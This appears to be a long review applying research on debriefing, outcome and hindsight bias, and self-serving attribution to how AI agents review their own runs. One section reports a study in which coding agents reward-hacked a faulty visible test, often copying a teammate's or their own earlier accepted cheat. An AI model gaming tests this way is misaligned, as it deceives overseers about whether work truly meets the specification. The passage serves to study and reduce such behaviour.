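People who have been through facilitated debriefs know what a good one involves and can more easily run one themselves. *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* cites Christiansen, Andersen and Dieckmann (2023), *Comparing reflection levels between facilitator-led and student-led debriefing in simulation training*, as evidence that this holds even for paramedic students with little experience of real patients. Brief training may not substitute for that experience. After an hour of instruction in giving feedback, dental students did not rate their self-led debriefs any more favorably against facilitated ones.

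A video record can show people things they didn't notice themselves doing. Kumar and Somerville reviewed a study of 146 nursing students in which those who watched a video during their self-led debrief ended up more confident and rated their communication more highly than students in the other groups. Those are self-ratings, but other researchers found that video improved suturing and slowed the loss of robotic surgery skills. Decker and colleagues nevertheless found no conclusive evidence that video improves learning from debriefs in general. Its value may depend on what the camera captures. *Post-Training Feedback*, a summary from the American Institutes for Research, notes that video captures conversation well but can miss what people do with automated equipment, because the instrument displays are hard to film.

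**A written guide.** Most of the self-led debriefs that Kumar and Somerville reviewed used a framework or checklist. They suggest that having some structure may matter more than which framework is used, since self-led debriefs were rated well with several different guides. But a guide that fits the event may work better than a generic one. In a study they describe, an online tool did part of a facilitator's job by identifying what teams of business students most needed to discuss. It asked each team member privately what had happened, ranked the themes that came up, and produced a custom guide for the team's discussion. Teams using it worked together better and then performed better than teams with a standard guide.

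**An example of good performance.** For practical skills, *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* recommends giving learners guidelines or a video of the task done well. This advice is untested, but a study by Kumar and Somerville comes close to testing it. In that study, 69 nursing students either wrote about their own performance or watched another group attempt a scenario and compared that group's performance with their own. When they repeated the scenario, the students who had watched another group communicated better than those who had written, but did not differ significantly from them on anything else. The group they watched was also not necessarily a good model.

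The wording of the questions also matters. *Exploring the role of self-led debriefings within simulation-based education* describes a study of nursing students' written debriefs in which analytical questions drew the highest proportion of critical reflection. Questions that asked students to evaluate themselves or plan for the future drew the lowest. This may be because evaluation questions invite a quick verdict. A student can answer "Did you communicate well?" with "mostly", but answering "Why did two people give the same drug?" requires explaining who knew what.

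This result is a reason to ask for the analysis before the plan, so that the plan can draw on it. It is not a reason to drop planning questions, because the researchers measured how reflective the answers were, not whether students did better next time. The soldiers in Haiti would have learned much less if they had explained the villagers' fear of dogs and then changed nothing.

### How self-led reviews go wrong

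Many self-led reviews stay shallow. Learners recount what happened, agree that communication could have been better and move on. In one study of online discussion boards, students didn't seem to understand what the debrief was for and didn't try to reflect on their own performance. One member can also do most of the talking. Physicians led 16 of the 17 self-led debriefs in the Toronto trial and a nurse led the other, so the nurses' observations may have received too little attention.

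A more serious problem arises when nobody present knows the right answer. Suppose three students all believe a drug should be given every ten minutes, when the correct interval is five. They can discuss the case honestly and in detail, agree that they gave the drug on time, and leave more confident in the mistake. Decker and colleagues warn that peer feedback can harm learning in this way when the peers' knowledge is limited. Kumar and Somerville add that such errors may persist into work with real patients. Better questions might not help these students, because they would base every answer on the same false belief.

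Many programs guard against this by adding a facilitator later. Most of the studies that Kumar and Somerville reviewed included a facilitated session, often after the researchers had finished measuring the self-led one's effect. Four studies combined the two kinds of debrief, and the combination did as well as or better than either kind alone. In one of them, nursing students who answered written questions by themselves before a facilitated discussion scored 15.6 for teamwork, compared with 13.9 for students who had only self-led debriefs and 13.7 for those who had only facilitated ones. People seem to benefit from working out their own account before an expert corrects it.

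### What carries over to an agent

An agent has some advantages over these learners. A full run record contains details that a video of people using automated equipment tends to miss. The agent also won't get tired or feel embarrassed about reviewing its own work, and it can answer a long list of analytical questions as often as a developer wants. Written guides should therefore be easy to adapt, although the agent may still answer the questions superficially.

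However patiently an agent reviews its run, it can't catch a mistake that it lacks the knowledge to recognize. Suppose a booking tool returns the status "held", which means that the airline will release the seat after an hour unless someone pays, but the agent thinks the flight is booked. When the agent reviews the complete record of the run, it finds the status, misreads it again and concludes that the booking succeeded. A second copy of the model could easily make the same mistake.

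The agent needs an equivalent of the students' guidelines and demonstration videos, such as the tool's documentation or the record of a similar run that an external check confirmed was successful. It also has to consult these sources when nothing seems unclear, because otherwise it has no reason to look up a word like "held". A review procedure could require it to list the assumptions its account depends on, including what each important tool reply means, and check them against a source. If no source covers an assumption, the agent should mark it as unverified so that a later run doesn't load a guess as a lesson.

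## Judging decisions rather than results, and successes as well as failures

Most reviews start from the result, which is a poor guide to the quality of the decision behind it because luck also affects the result. An agent that saves lessons from its runs can therefore learn to avoid a sound decision that happened to fail, or to repeat a careless one that happened to succeed.

Psychologists distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias. Outcome bias means rating the same decision as better or worse because of its result. Hindsight bias means believing, after learning the result, that it was more foreseeable than it was. The two often occur together, but a reviewer can show outcome bias without hindsight bias, for example by remembering correctly that an operation had an 8 percent death rate and still thinking less of the surgeon because the patient died. The alternative is process focus, which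 means judging a decision by what people knew and did at the time.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher than those that turned out badly.

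The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, as did the four who said they had ignored the result.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, and a death would then be reasonable evidence that he had overlooked it. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could have had inside knowledge. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man's decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the certain $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

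The finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The effect size was between 0.77 and 1.1, larger than in the original experiment, where students had seen both versions and some had repeated their earlier rating. Among people who said that results should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though the confidence interval was wide (0.21 to 1.08). People who agree with the principle evidently still break it, so telling an agent to "ignore the outcome" may not help much either.

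However, results are sometimes legitimate evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe two such situations. In the first, the reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, so a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. In the second, nobody knows the odds, so each result helps to estimate them, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps someone estimate how many are red. An agent with a full run record can usually see what it knew at the time, but it often doesn't know the odds.

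### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias. People read short accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a war on the northern frontier of British India, and estimated how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told an ending rated it more likely, even when it was false. Knowing an ending also changed which facts they considered relevant. This second effect may do more damage in a review, because reviewers explain what happened using the facts that seem relevant afterwards.

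Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the failures, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 among 431 people in Brazil. The other failure may not be independent, because both studies also examined depressive symptoms and describe their null result in almost the same words. An older meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an average correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. Hindsight bias is probably real, but smaller and less dependable than outcome bias in the bypass case.

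Hindsight bias also has several components that don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recorded their expectations, learned what happened and then tried to recall what they had expected. Their recollections shifted toward the actual result by about 7 points. But they rated the result as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, the reverse of the usual bias. The recall error is the easiest of these components to prevent, since anyone can write down what they expect.

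Some hindsight bias is a side effect of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, revisit an experiment in which people estimated values and then learned the true ones. The participants misremembered their estimates as closer to the truth, but they also made better estimates for new items. A reviewer that has learned something has good reason to change its view of the next decision, but it would be wrong to assume that it held the new view all along. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) points out that people who make this mistake underestimate how much they still have to learn.

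### What one failure should change

Suppose an agent can pay for flights through two services. Its log shows that service A has completed 270 of 300 payments, or 90 percent, and service B 180 of 300, or 60 percent. The agent chooses A, and the payment fails. If the agent reviews only the result, it concludes that A was the wrong choice and saves the lesson "Use B." If it follows that lesson for the next 100 bookings, it can expect about 40 failed payments instead of 10.

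An agent that switches services after any failure will eventually abandon the better one, probably within ten bookings. If 90 percent of payments through the better service succeed, the chance of at least one failure in ten payments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

In a process-focused review, the agent adds the failure to the log. Service A has now completed 270 of 301 payments, or 89.7 percent, and is still the much better choice. The decision was sound and failures like this are to be expected, so the agent should change nothing.

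A single failure is a stronger reason to doubt A when the agent has little experience with it. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely and had made only two earlier payments through A, both successful, it might reasonably put A's success rate at 75 percent. One failure would lower that to 60 percent.

A failure also matters if it is a sign that the service has gone down. Suppose A completes 90 percent of payments when it is working, but is down 2 percent of the time and stays down for the next attempt. The probability that a failure comes from an outage is:

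0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 17 percent

The next payment through A then has about a 75 percent chance of success, which is still higher than B's. But if A is down 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives a 53 percent chance of an outage, and the next payment through A has only a 43 percent chance of success, so the agent should switch to B for that payment. Its original choice of A was still correct, so it should keep the lesson "If A fails, try B next" rather than the much broader "Use B."

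### Holding people accountable for process or outcome

Organizations face a similar choice when they decide what to hold people accountable for. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, compared people who expected to justify how they reached their judgments with people who expected to be evaluated only on accuracy. Judgment tended to improve under process accountability but not under outcome accountability.

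In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and process, and has not revealed its own view. People who have to account for a decision they have already made tend to look for ways to defend it, and an agent's self-review usually begins after the decision has been made.

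Some organizations have turned this research into advice. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) tells people who review a probation officer's cases to consider what the officer knew at the time before they give feedback. It also suggests asking officers what they would do in other scenarios, to find out whether they are relying on a rule only because it once worked in a different situation.

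But process accountability isn't always better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those who answered for reasoning in the recommended way (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. However, forecasters under process accountability shared knowledge more usefully. Combining the two produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

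These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the number of results. When the odds are uncertain, a single result mostly reflects luck. Over many forecasts, luck tends to average out, so we can tell from the scores whether someone's way of reasoning works.

Process accountability fails when people follow a poor procedure. Suppose a procedure tells an agent that books flights to confirm each payment by checking that the tool returned no error, but the tool also returns no error when a bank has put the payment on hold. The agent performs every step correctly, so a reviewer who looks only at its process approves every run. The flaw shows up only when airlines start canceling the reservations. A reviewer should therefore judge a single decision by its process and the procedure by its results over many runs.

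### Reviewing successes

A review held only after failures will miss errors that happened to do no harm. Armies have tended to review only failures. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied an elite Israeli army unit whose reviews normally covered only what had gone wrong, and tested whether soldiers would improve more if they also discussed their successes.

The 98 soldiers, aged 18 to 20, were learning to navigate on foot. For each exercise, a soldier memorized a route and then walked it alone for several hours, trying to reach about five points quickly without opening a map. Afterwards he had a one-to-one review of about 15 minutes with a commander. The army would not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, so one whole company continued to review only failures, while the other reviewed both failures and successes. It also ruled out a group with no reviews and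 a group that reviewed only successes.

In the second company, commanders asked about the decisions that had led to good performance as well as bad. Reviews took about the same time in both companies. The final score combined the number of points reached, speed and how rarely the soldier had consulted the map. The analysis included only 76 soldiers because not everyone completed all the exercises.

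| Exercise in the second week | Failures only | Failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First analyzed | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second analyzed | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third analyzed | 71.3 | 76.4 |

Neither company had significantly better scores overall, but the company that also reviewed successes improved faster, by 30 points compared with 17. Ellis and Davidi treat this difference as statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but their test statistic, F(1, 74) = 3.795, gives a p-value of about 0.055.

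The design is a bigger problem than the p-value. The test treats the 76 soldiers as independent, but the researchers allocated only two companies. Each company had its own three commanders, and the companies trained in the same area a week apart, so differences in teaching or weather could have produced the result. The company that improved more also started lower, which left it more room to recover from a poor start. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, but its final lead was about 5 points, and individual scores typically varied by 19 to 26 points around their averages. One researcher, who knew the hypothesis, also sat in on every review.

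Interviews with ten soldiers from each company provide some further support. The researchers counted how many causes each soldier gave for a success and for a failure. At first, soldiers in both companies explained failures in more detail than successes. After one company had used the new reviews for a week, the average number of causes its soldiers gave for a success rose from 4.2 to 7.3, while the other company's average barely changed (3.8 to 4.0). After the other company adopted the new reviews, its average rose to 7.1. But people who have spent a week discussing their successes will have more to say about them, and the increase doesn't establish that they navigate better.

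The study is a good reason to include successes in a trial of self-review, but it is too weak a basis for predicting how much reviewing them would help. It also can't show whether reviewing successes is useful by itself.

In a later laboratory study, *Learning from Successful and Failed Experience*, Ellis, Mendel and Nir (2006) compared reviews of correct actions, wrong actions or both. After a success, people learned most from reviewing their wrong actions. After a failure, any of the reviews helped. Ellis and other colleagues later gave slightly different advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *From Failing to Fortune*, they recommend discussing both correct and wrong actions after a failure, and only the wrong ones after a success. They suggest that people may feel safer discussing their mistakes when things have gone well.

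The advice makes sense even for an agent that doesn't need to feel safe, because a successful run has no visible problem to prompt a search for errors. The agent won't look for them unless the review requires it. A soldier in the Israeli study explained one of his successes by saying he had found two of the points by chance. Anyone reviewing only his score would have credited his navigation.

### Lessons that agents draw from luck

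Language models also seem to be influenced by results. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a study by Almeida and colleagues (2024) in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates the influence of past cases' facts from that of their recorded outcomes, and found that the two push a model's approval decision in opposite directions. An agent that retrieves an old run along with its result may therefore be swayed by the result, independently of how similar the old run is to the current case.

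Nakayashiki tested for almost the same mistake as in the payment example. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which either worked or failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run, using a published instruction for agents that learn from experience. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

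Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases when it read a lesson written after a chance failure, and in 0.4 percent when it read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools beyond what was in the log, so reading it should have made no difference.

The models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these conditions, and two other models were only slightly affected. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and did not show that the choice was wrong. The other six models were misled more often. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after a chance failure, depending on what they read.

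| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson written with decision-quality note | Lesson written with no-change option | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

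The decision-quality note, a three-sentence version of process focus, told the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew before the result, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The note lowered the average across all 11 models from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. A different instruction, which had the same wording after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. We can't tell which of those two features caused the drop. Still, the standard instruction for failures asks for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", and a model that has to recommend something after every failure will sometimes recommend abandoning a good decision.

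Some of these choices were more defensible than others, because an agent that isn't sure whether a tool is still broken has some reason to avoid it, as in the payment example. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by only about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log described failures as independent one-off events, and by about 18 points in the half where the log had no information on this. A log that records how often failures occur in succession would help an agent judge whether a tool is still broken.

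Lucky successes did little harm in this experiment. When the earlier agent had chosen the worse tool and it happened to work, later sessions almost never repeated the choice. But those sessions had a long log showing which tool was better. Without such a log, an agent's only evidence might be the lucky success.

Asking a model to judge the process has its own risks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a model judging an answer ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. Models can also mistake good writing for good decisions. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model scoring written advice ranked the system that made the worst decisions highest. That system recommended too many interventions, at length and with confidence. The test covered only one task and one family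 of judges, but it is a reason to have reviewers check particular decisions against the log rather than rate how reasonable an account sounds.

### When acceptance is all that counts

An agent's result is often just the output of an automatic check, which can be wrong. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty visible test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified.

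Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions, which an automatic check labeled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also rose without an example to copy. When single agents with an empty record read a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

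In the condition most relevant to self-review, Vaid showed agents no teammates' work, only an accepted cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 copied it. An agent that saves its successful runs as examples could easily create the same problem, because it would save a run that passed by cheating as a success. Seeing honest failures also increased cheating, from none of the agents with an empty record to 14 percent of those shown six honest teammates failing the faulty test.

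These agents were not reviewing their work, and the accepted cheat gave them a working method as well as a sign of approval. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it "rejected", so approval can't fully explain the copying. It still mattered a good deal, since adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Models again differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

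The cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. In that case, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. This is one reason to start the next task in a new context, although a note that explicitly recommended the cheat might have led to more cheating.

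Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their code to. In a self-review, an agent that passes a check should therefore also ask how it passed and whether the same approach would work on inputs the visible tests don't cover.

### Writing down expectations first

Recording expectations before acting is a simple protection against hindsight bias. For an important decision, an agent could note the options it considered, what it expects to happen, how likely it thinks that is, and what result would make it change its approach. It would add this note to the run record before the tool returns anything, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct its thinking during the later review.

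In the payment example, the agent might write: "I'm using A because it has completed 270 of 300 payments, so the chance of success is about 90 percent. If it fails, check whether A is down before trying again." A reviewer who reads this after a failure can see that the agent had allowed for one, so it would be hard to claim that A was obviously the wrong choice.

Such notes become more useful as they accumulate. If an agent makes 20 independent decisions and gives each a 90 percent chance of success, about 18 should succeed. If only 12 do, bad luck is a poor explanation, because accurate estimates would produce so few successes less than once in 2,000 such sets. The agent's estimates are too high, even if each decision looked reasonable in its own review. Scoring estimates this way holds the agent accountable for outcomes, which helped the forecasters in the ten-month tournament, without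 blaming any one decision for its result.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. People's memories of their expectations drift toward the result, and a written note prevents that. People can also correct for hindsight to some extent if asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first gave the actual outcome an average probability of 59 percent, then 49 percent when told to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Neither finding shows that recording expectations improves later decisions, in people or in agents.

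A written probability wouldn't cure outcome bias either. The students who rated the bypass operation were told of the 8 percent risk and still rated the physician lower when the patient died. A stronger protection is to hide the result until the reviewer has judged the decision. This is hard to arrange for people who were there, but easy for an agent. The harness can give a fresh session the run record up to the decision, ask whether the decision was sound, and save the answer before revealing what happened. Nakayashiki's instructions were not a test of this, because the model that wrote the lesson always knew the result.

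The reviewer still needs to see the result, since it may expose a false assumption or a tool that has stopped working. After that, the wording of the review can show that hindsight has influenced it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased phrasing in news articles, lists warning signs such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known". Its example of a fair retrospective includes both the division among analysts at the time and the later events that supported the critics. An agent could apply the same standard by requiring any claim that it "should have known" something to cite a line in the run record that contained the information before the decision. If no such line exists, the review may still offer a useful lesson, but it hasn't shown that the decision was bad.

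## Self-serving explanations in people and what reduces them

A reviewer who judges a decision fairly still has to explain what went wrong, and people tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances or other people. This tendency is called self-serving attribution. For example, a student might attribute a good exam result to hard work and a bad one to unfair questions.

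Psychologists have two accounts of why people give self-serving explanations. On the motivational account, people do it to protect their self-regard, because admitting a mistake hurts. The informational account is based on expectations rather than feelings. People usually expect to succeed, so they take a success as their plan working and assume that something outside interfered when they fail.

*Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias* (Campbell and Sedikides, 1999) pooled experiments on the bias and found that it grows when something threatens people's view of themselves, as the motivational account predicts. Both accounts could still be right, but the informational one is easier to apply to agents, because a model could blame a slow website for a failed booking even if it has no self-image to protect.

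### How strong the bias is

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) examined whether people explain good events by causes that are more internal (about themselves), more stable (likely to last) and more global (affecting much else) than the causes they give for bad events. A student thesis by Coalson reports that the average effect size across 266 studies was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), which is a large effect.

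Mezulis and colleagues found a weaker self-serving bias among people from Eastern cultures than among Westerners. A 2007 meta-analysis of self-enhancement, the broader habit of seeing oneself in a good light, found an effect size of 0.87 among Westerners, 0.52 among Asian Americans and practically zero among East Asians.

A more recent meta-analysis covers 10,515 athletes explaining real results. They tended to credit themselves for wins and blame outside factors for losses (effect size 0.62), though the researchers found some sign that journals had favored positive results. The bias appears outside the laboratory too, but it may be smaller there.

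*The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, a meta-analysis of 173 studies, found that when events were bad, people explained their own behavior more by their situation, and other people's more by their character. The pattern reversed for good events, which is what self-serving attribution would produce. Overall there was almost no difference, with average effects between −0.016 and 0.095, contrary to an older theory that people explain their own behavior by their situation and other people's by their character whether events are good or bad.

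These averages measure the difference between how people explain success and how they explain failure, but that difference isn't always a mistake. An agent that makes payments through a service with a 90 percent success rate would be right to credit its choice of service when a payment goes through and blame bad luck when one doesn't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people to tell that they failed, but researchers can't randomly assign real outcomes such as the results of a football season. Researchers need to know the true causes to find out how often people's excuses are false.

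### Surgeons' own failures and their colleagues'

If people blame their failures on outside causes, they have less reason to change what they do. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) looked for this effect among heart surgeons learning to do bypass operations without stopping the heart. The data covered 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital, which happened about 3 percent of the time.

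The researchers estimated how each surgeon's past results, and those of colleagues at the same hospital, predicted whether the next patient would die. They adjusted for the patient's condition and for lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, as well as for improvements over time. Converted from their coefficients, the results were:

- Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients went with about 19 percent higher odds of death for the next patient.
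- Each earlier success of the surgeon's own went with about 0.7 percent lower odds.
- Each earlier death among colleagues' patients went with about 3.5 percent lower odds.

Surgeons' results therefore got worse after their own failures, rather than just improving less than they did after successes. They still improved with experience overall, because at a death rate of 3 percent a surgeon has about 32 successes for every death, and the benefit of those successes slightly outweighs the harm associated with one death.

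Surgeons seemed to learn more from a failure if they had already had many successes, or if their colleagues had also failed. KC and colleagues suggest that past success makes a failure less threatening and easier to understand.

But nobody asked the surgeons why their patients had died. The researchers say that their design can't identify the mechanism, so self-serving attribution is only their proposed explanation. A surgeon whose skill was declining, or who had begun to take riskier cases, would also have past deaths followed by more deaths. The researchers found no significant link between surgeons' past failures and their patients' measured risk, but they couldn't rule out changes that the records missed. The data also included only about 195 deaths, fewer than three per surgeon. The finding about colleagues is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.08 in the test comparing colleagues'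 failures with their successes.

The pattern may not hold where failure is normal. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive* reports the reverse in Formula One racing, where competitors learned from others' success and their own failure. This would fit the informational account, because people who expect to lose have less reason to attribute a loss to outside causes.

Francesca Gino, a co-author of the surgeon study, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025. Investigators had found research misconduct in four of her papers, according to UW–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher*. *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that she denies any misconduct. The surgeon study was not one of the four papers, but an independent replication would be useful.

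### Do people tune out when they fail?

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested learning from failure more directly in five studies with 1,674 participants, reported in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). People answered questions with two possible answers, then learned whether they had been right or wrong. Either result revealed the correct answer, but people told they were wrong did worse on a later test than those told they were right. Participants learned just as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, so the researchers concluded that failure hurts people's egos and makes them stop paying attention.

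Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the experiment twice, with 260 people each time, and found the same effect both times. Participants guessed three times which of two symbols in an invented script had a given meaning, and the researchers told each person either that all three guesses were right or that all three were wrong. In one experiment, the researchers also told some participants that they would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer on the later test, and told others that they would gain 50 cents for each right one. The actual payments were the same. In the other experiment, they showed some participants the correct answer after each guess.

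| Condition | Success group's score above chance (d) | Failure group's score above chance (d) | Difference between the groups (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment described as a gain | 1.49 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Payment described as a loss | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Told only "correct" or "incorrect" | 1.26 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Also shown the correct answer | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The difference between the success and failure groups was no longer statistically significant when the payment was described as a loss or when people were shown the correct answer. But describing the payment as a loss narrowed the gap partly because the success group did worse. The evidence for showing the correct answer is also weaker than this result suggests, because the direct test of whether it changed the effect of failure was not significant (p = 0.084).

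*Learning from failure* (2024) replicated the original effect again in a set of six experiments with 1,306 people. In the last experiment, participants received feedback and then a short lesson on the rule behind the answers. Failure then did not harm learning, and in some conditions those who had failed learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

The effect is clearly repeatable, but its meaning is disputed. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a problem with the symbol task. Suppose someone guesses that the first symbol means an animal and the second an object. The later test reverses the question and asks which symbol means an object. A person who ignored the feedback and stuck to the first guess would pick the second symbol, which is right if the original guess was right and wrong if it was wrong.

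If half of each group learns from the feedback and the other half sticks to its guesses, the success group scores 100 percent and the failure group 50 percent, although both learned equally. The commentary's author also reproduced the effect in an experiment that gave people no feedback during the task. In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"*, the original researchers accept that consistent answering explains the results of some versions of the task, but not of theirs. The finding about other people's failures doesn't settle the disagreement, because people who only watched had no guesses of their own to stick to.

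Even when ego isn't threatened, learning from failure in this task takes more effort than learning from success. As Keith and colleagues note, people have to work out that the other answer was right and then remember an option they didn't choose. Effort can't fully explain the result in people, because Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found an effect even when failure was easier to learn from. But the extra effort is a good reason for an agent's review to state the correct action in full, since "don't use the cached price" leaves the agent to work out what to use on the next run.

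### What reduces the bias

**Clear responsibility.** People can more easily blame something else when nobody has settled who was responsible for what. In the working paper *'My Bad!'*, Myers, Staats and Gino (2014) combined field and laboratory data and found that people were more likely to attribute a failure to themselves when responsibility was clear, and that they then put more effort into learning from it. Gino co-authored this paper too, but it was also not one of the four.

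The timing of accountability probably matters. Lerner and Tetlock's review found that it works best when people know about it before they form an opinion. An agent's instructions could therefore state before the run that the agent is responsible for reading every tool reply and for checking that a booking exists. If it then passes over an error message, it can't easily blame the payment tool in its review.

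Evidence that is hard to dispute can rule out some excuses. After the US Army introduced numbered helmets, a soldier could no longer say that the umpire had imagined the hit. But a record of what happened doesn't settle why it happened. The pooled studies of debriefs suggest that objective records improve performance, but they didn't measure whether people's explanations became more honest. The idea that records reduce self-serving explanations therefore rests mostly on common sense.

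**Comparison with peers.** A pilot who blames the weather for a missed target will find that explanation harder to defend if three other pilots hit the target in the same weather. An agent can make the same comparison across runs. If 20 runs used the same slow website and 17 completed the booking, slowness is a poor explanation for a failure. If all 20 failed, slowness is a much more plausible explanation.

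In experiments on "blame contagion", people who saw someone blame another person for a failure were more likely to shift the blame for their own failures, even though they considered such blaming inappropriate. An agent that reads earlier reviews might similarly pick up their excuses, so it should compare the run records before reading those reviews.

**A review without penalties.** Administrative consequences make ratings less accurate. Research on performance appraisal finds that people also become more defensive, share less information and are less open to feedback when they think a rating could bring punishment. This is a serious problem for a review, because often only the person who made the mistake knows why it happened.

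In the experiment with losses, people learned more from failure when they stood to lose money for wrong answers on the next test. They lost nothing by admitting the earlier failure, so this result does not contradict the previous point. It makes sense to set high stakes for the next performance without penalizing candor about the last one.

An external check can determine whether an agent's run passes before the review begins, and nothing the agent writes in its review should change that verdict. The same concern applies if developers reward or penalize a model in training for what it admits in its reviews.

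### Post-flight reviews in a fighter squadron

*How organizations learn* (2006) describes a close study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli Air Force F-16 squadron that seems to have made candid review routine. Pilots used the reviews to make sense of what had happened, to find and correct errors, and to draw lessons for individuals, the squadron and the whole air force. The researchers credit five shared values and the assumption that people improve mainly by examining their own experience critically.

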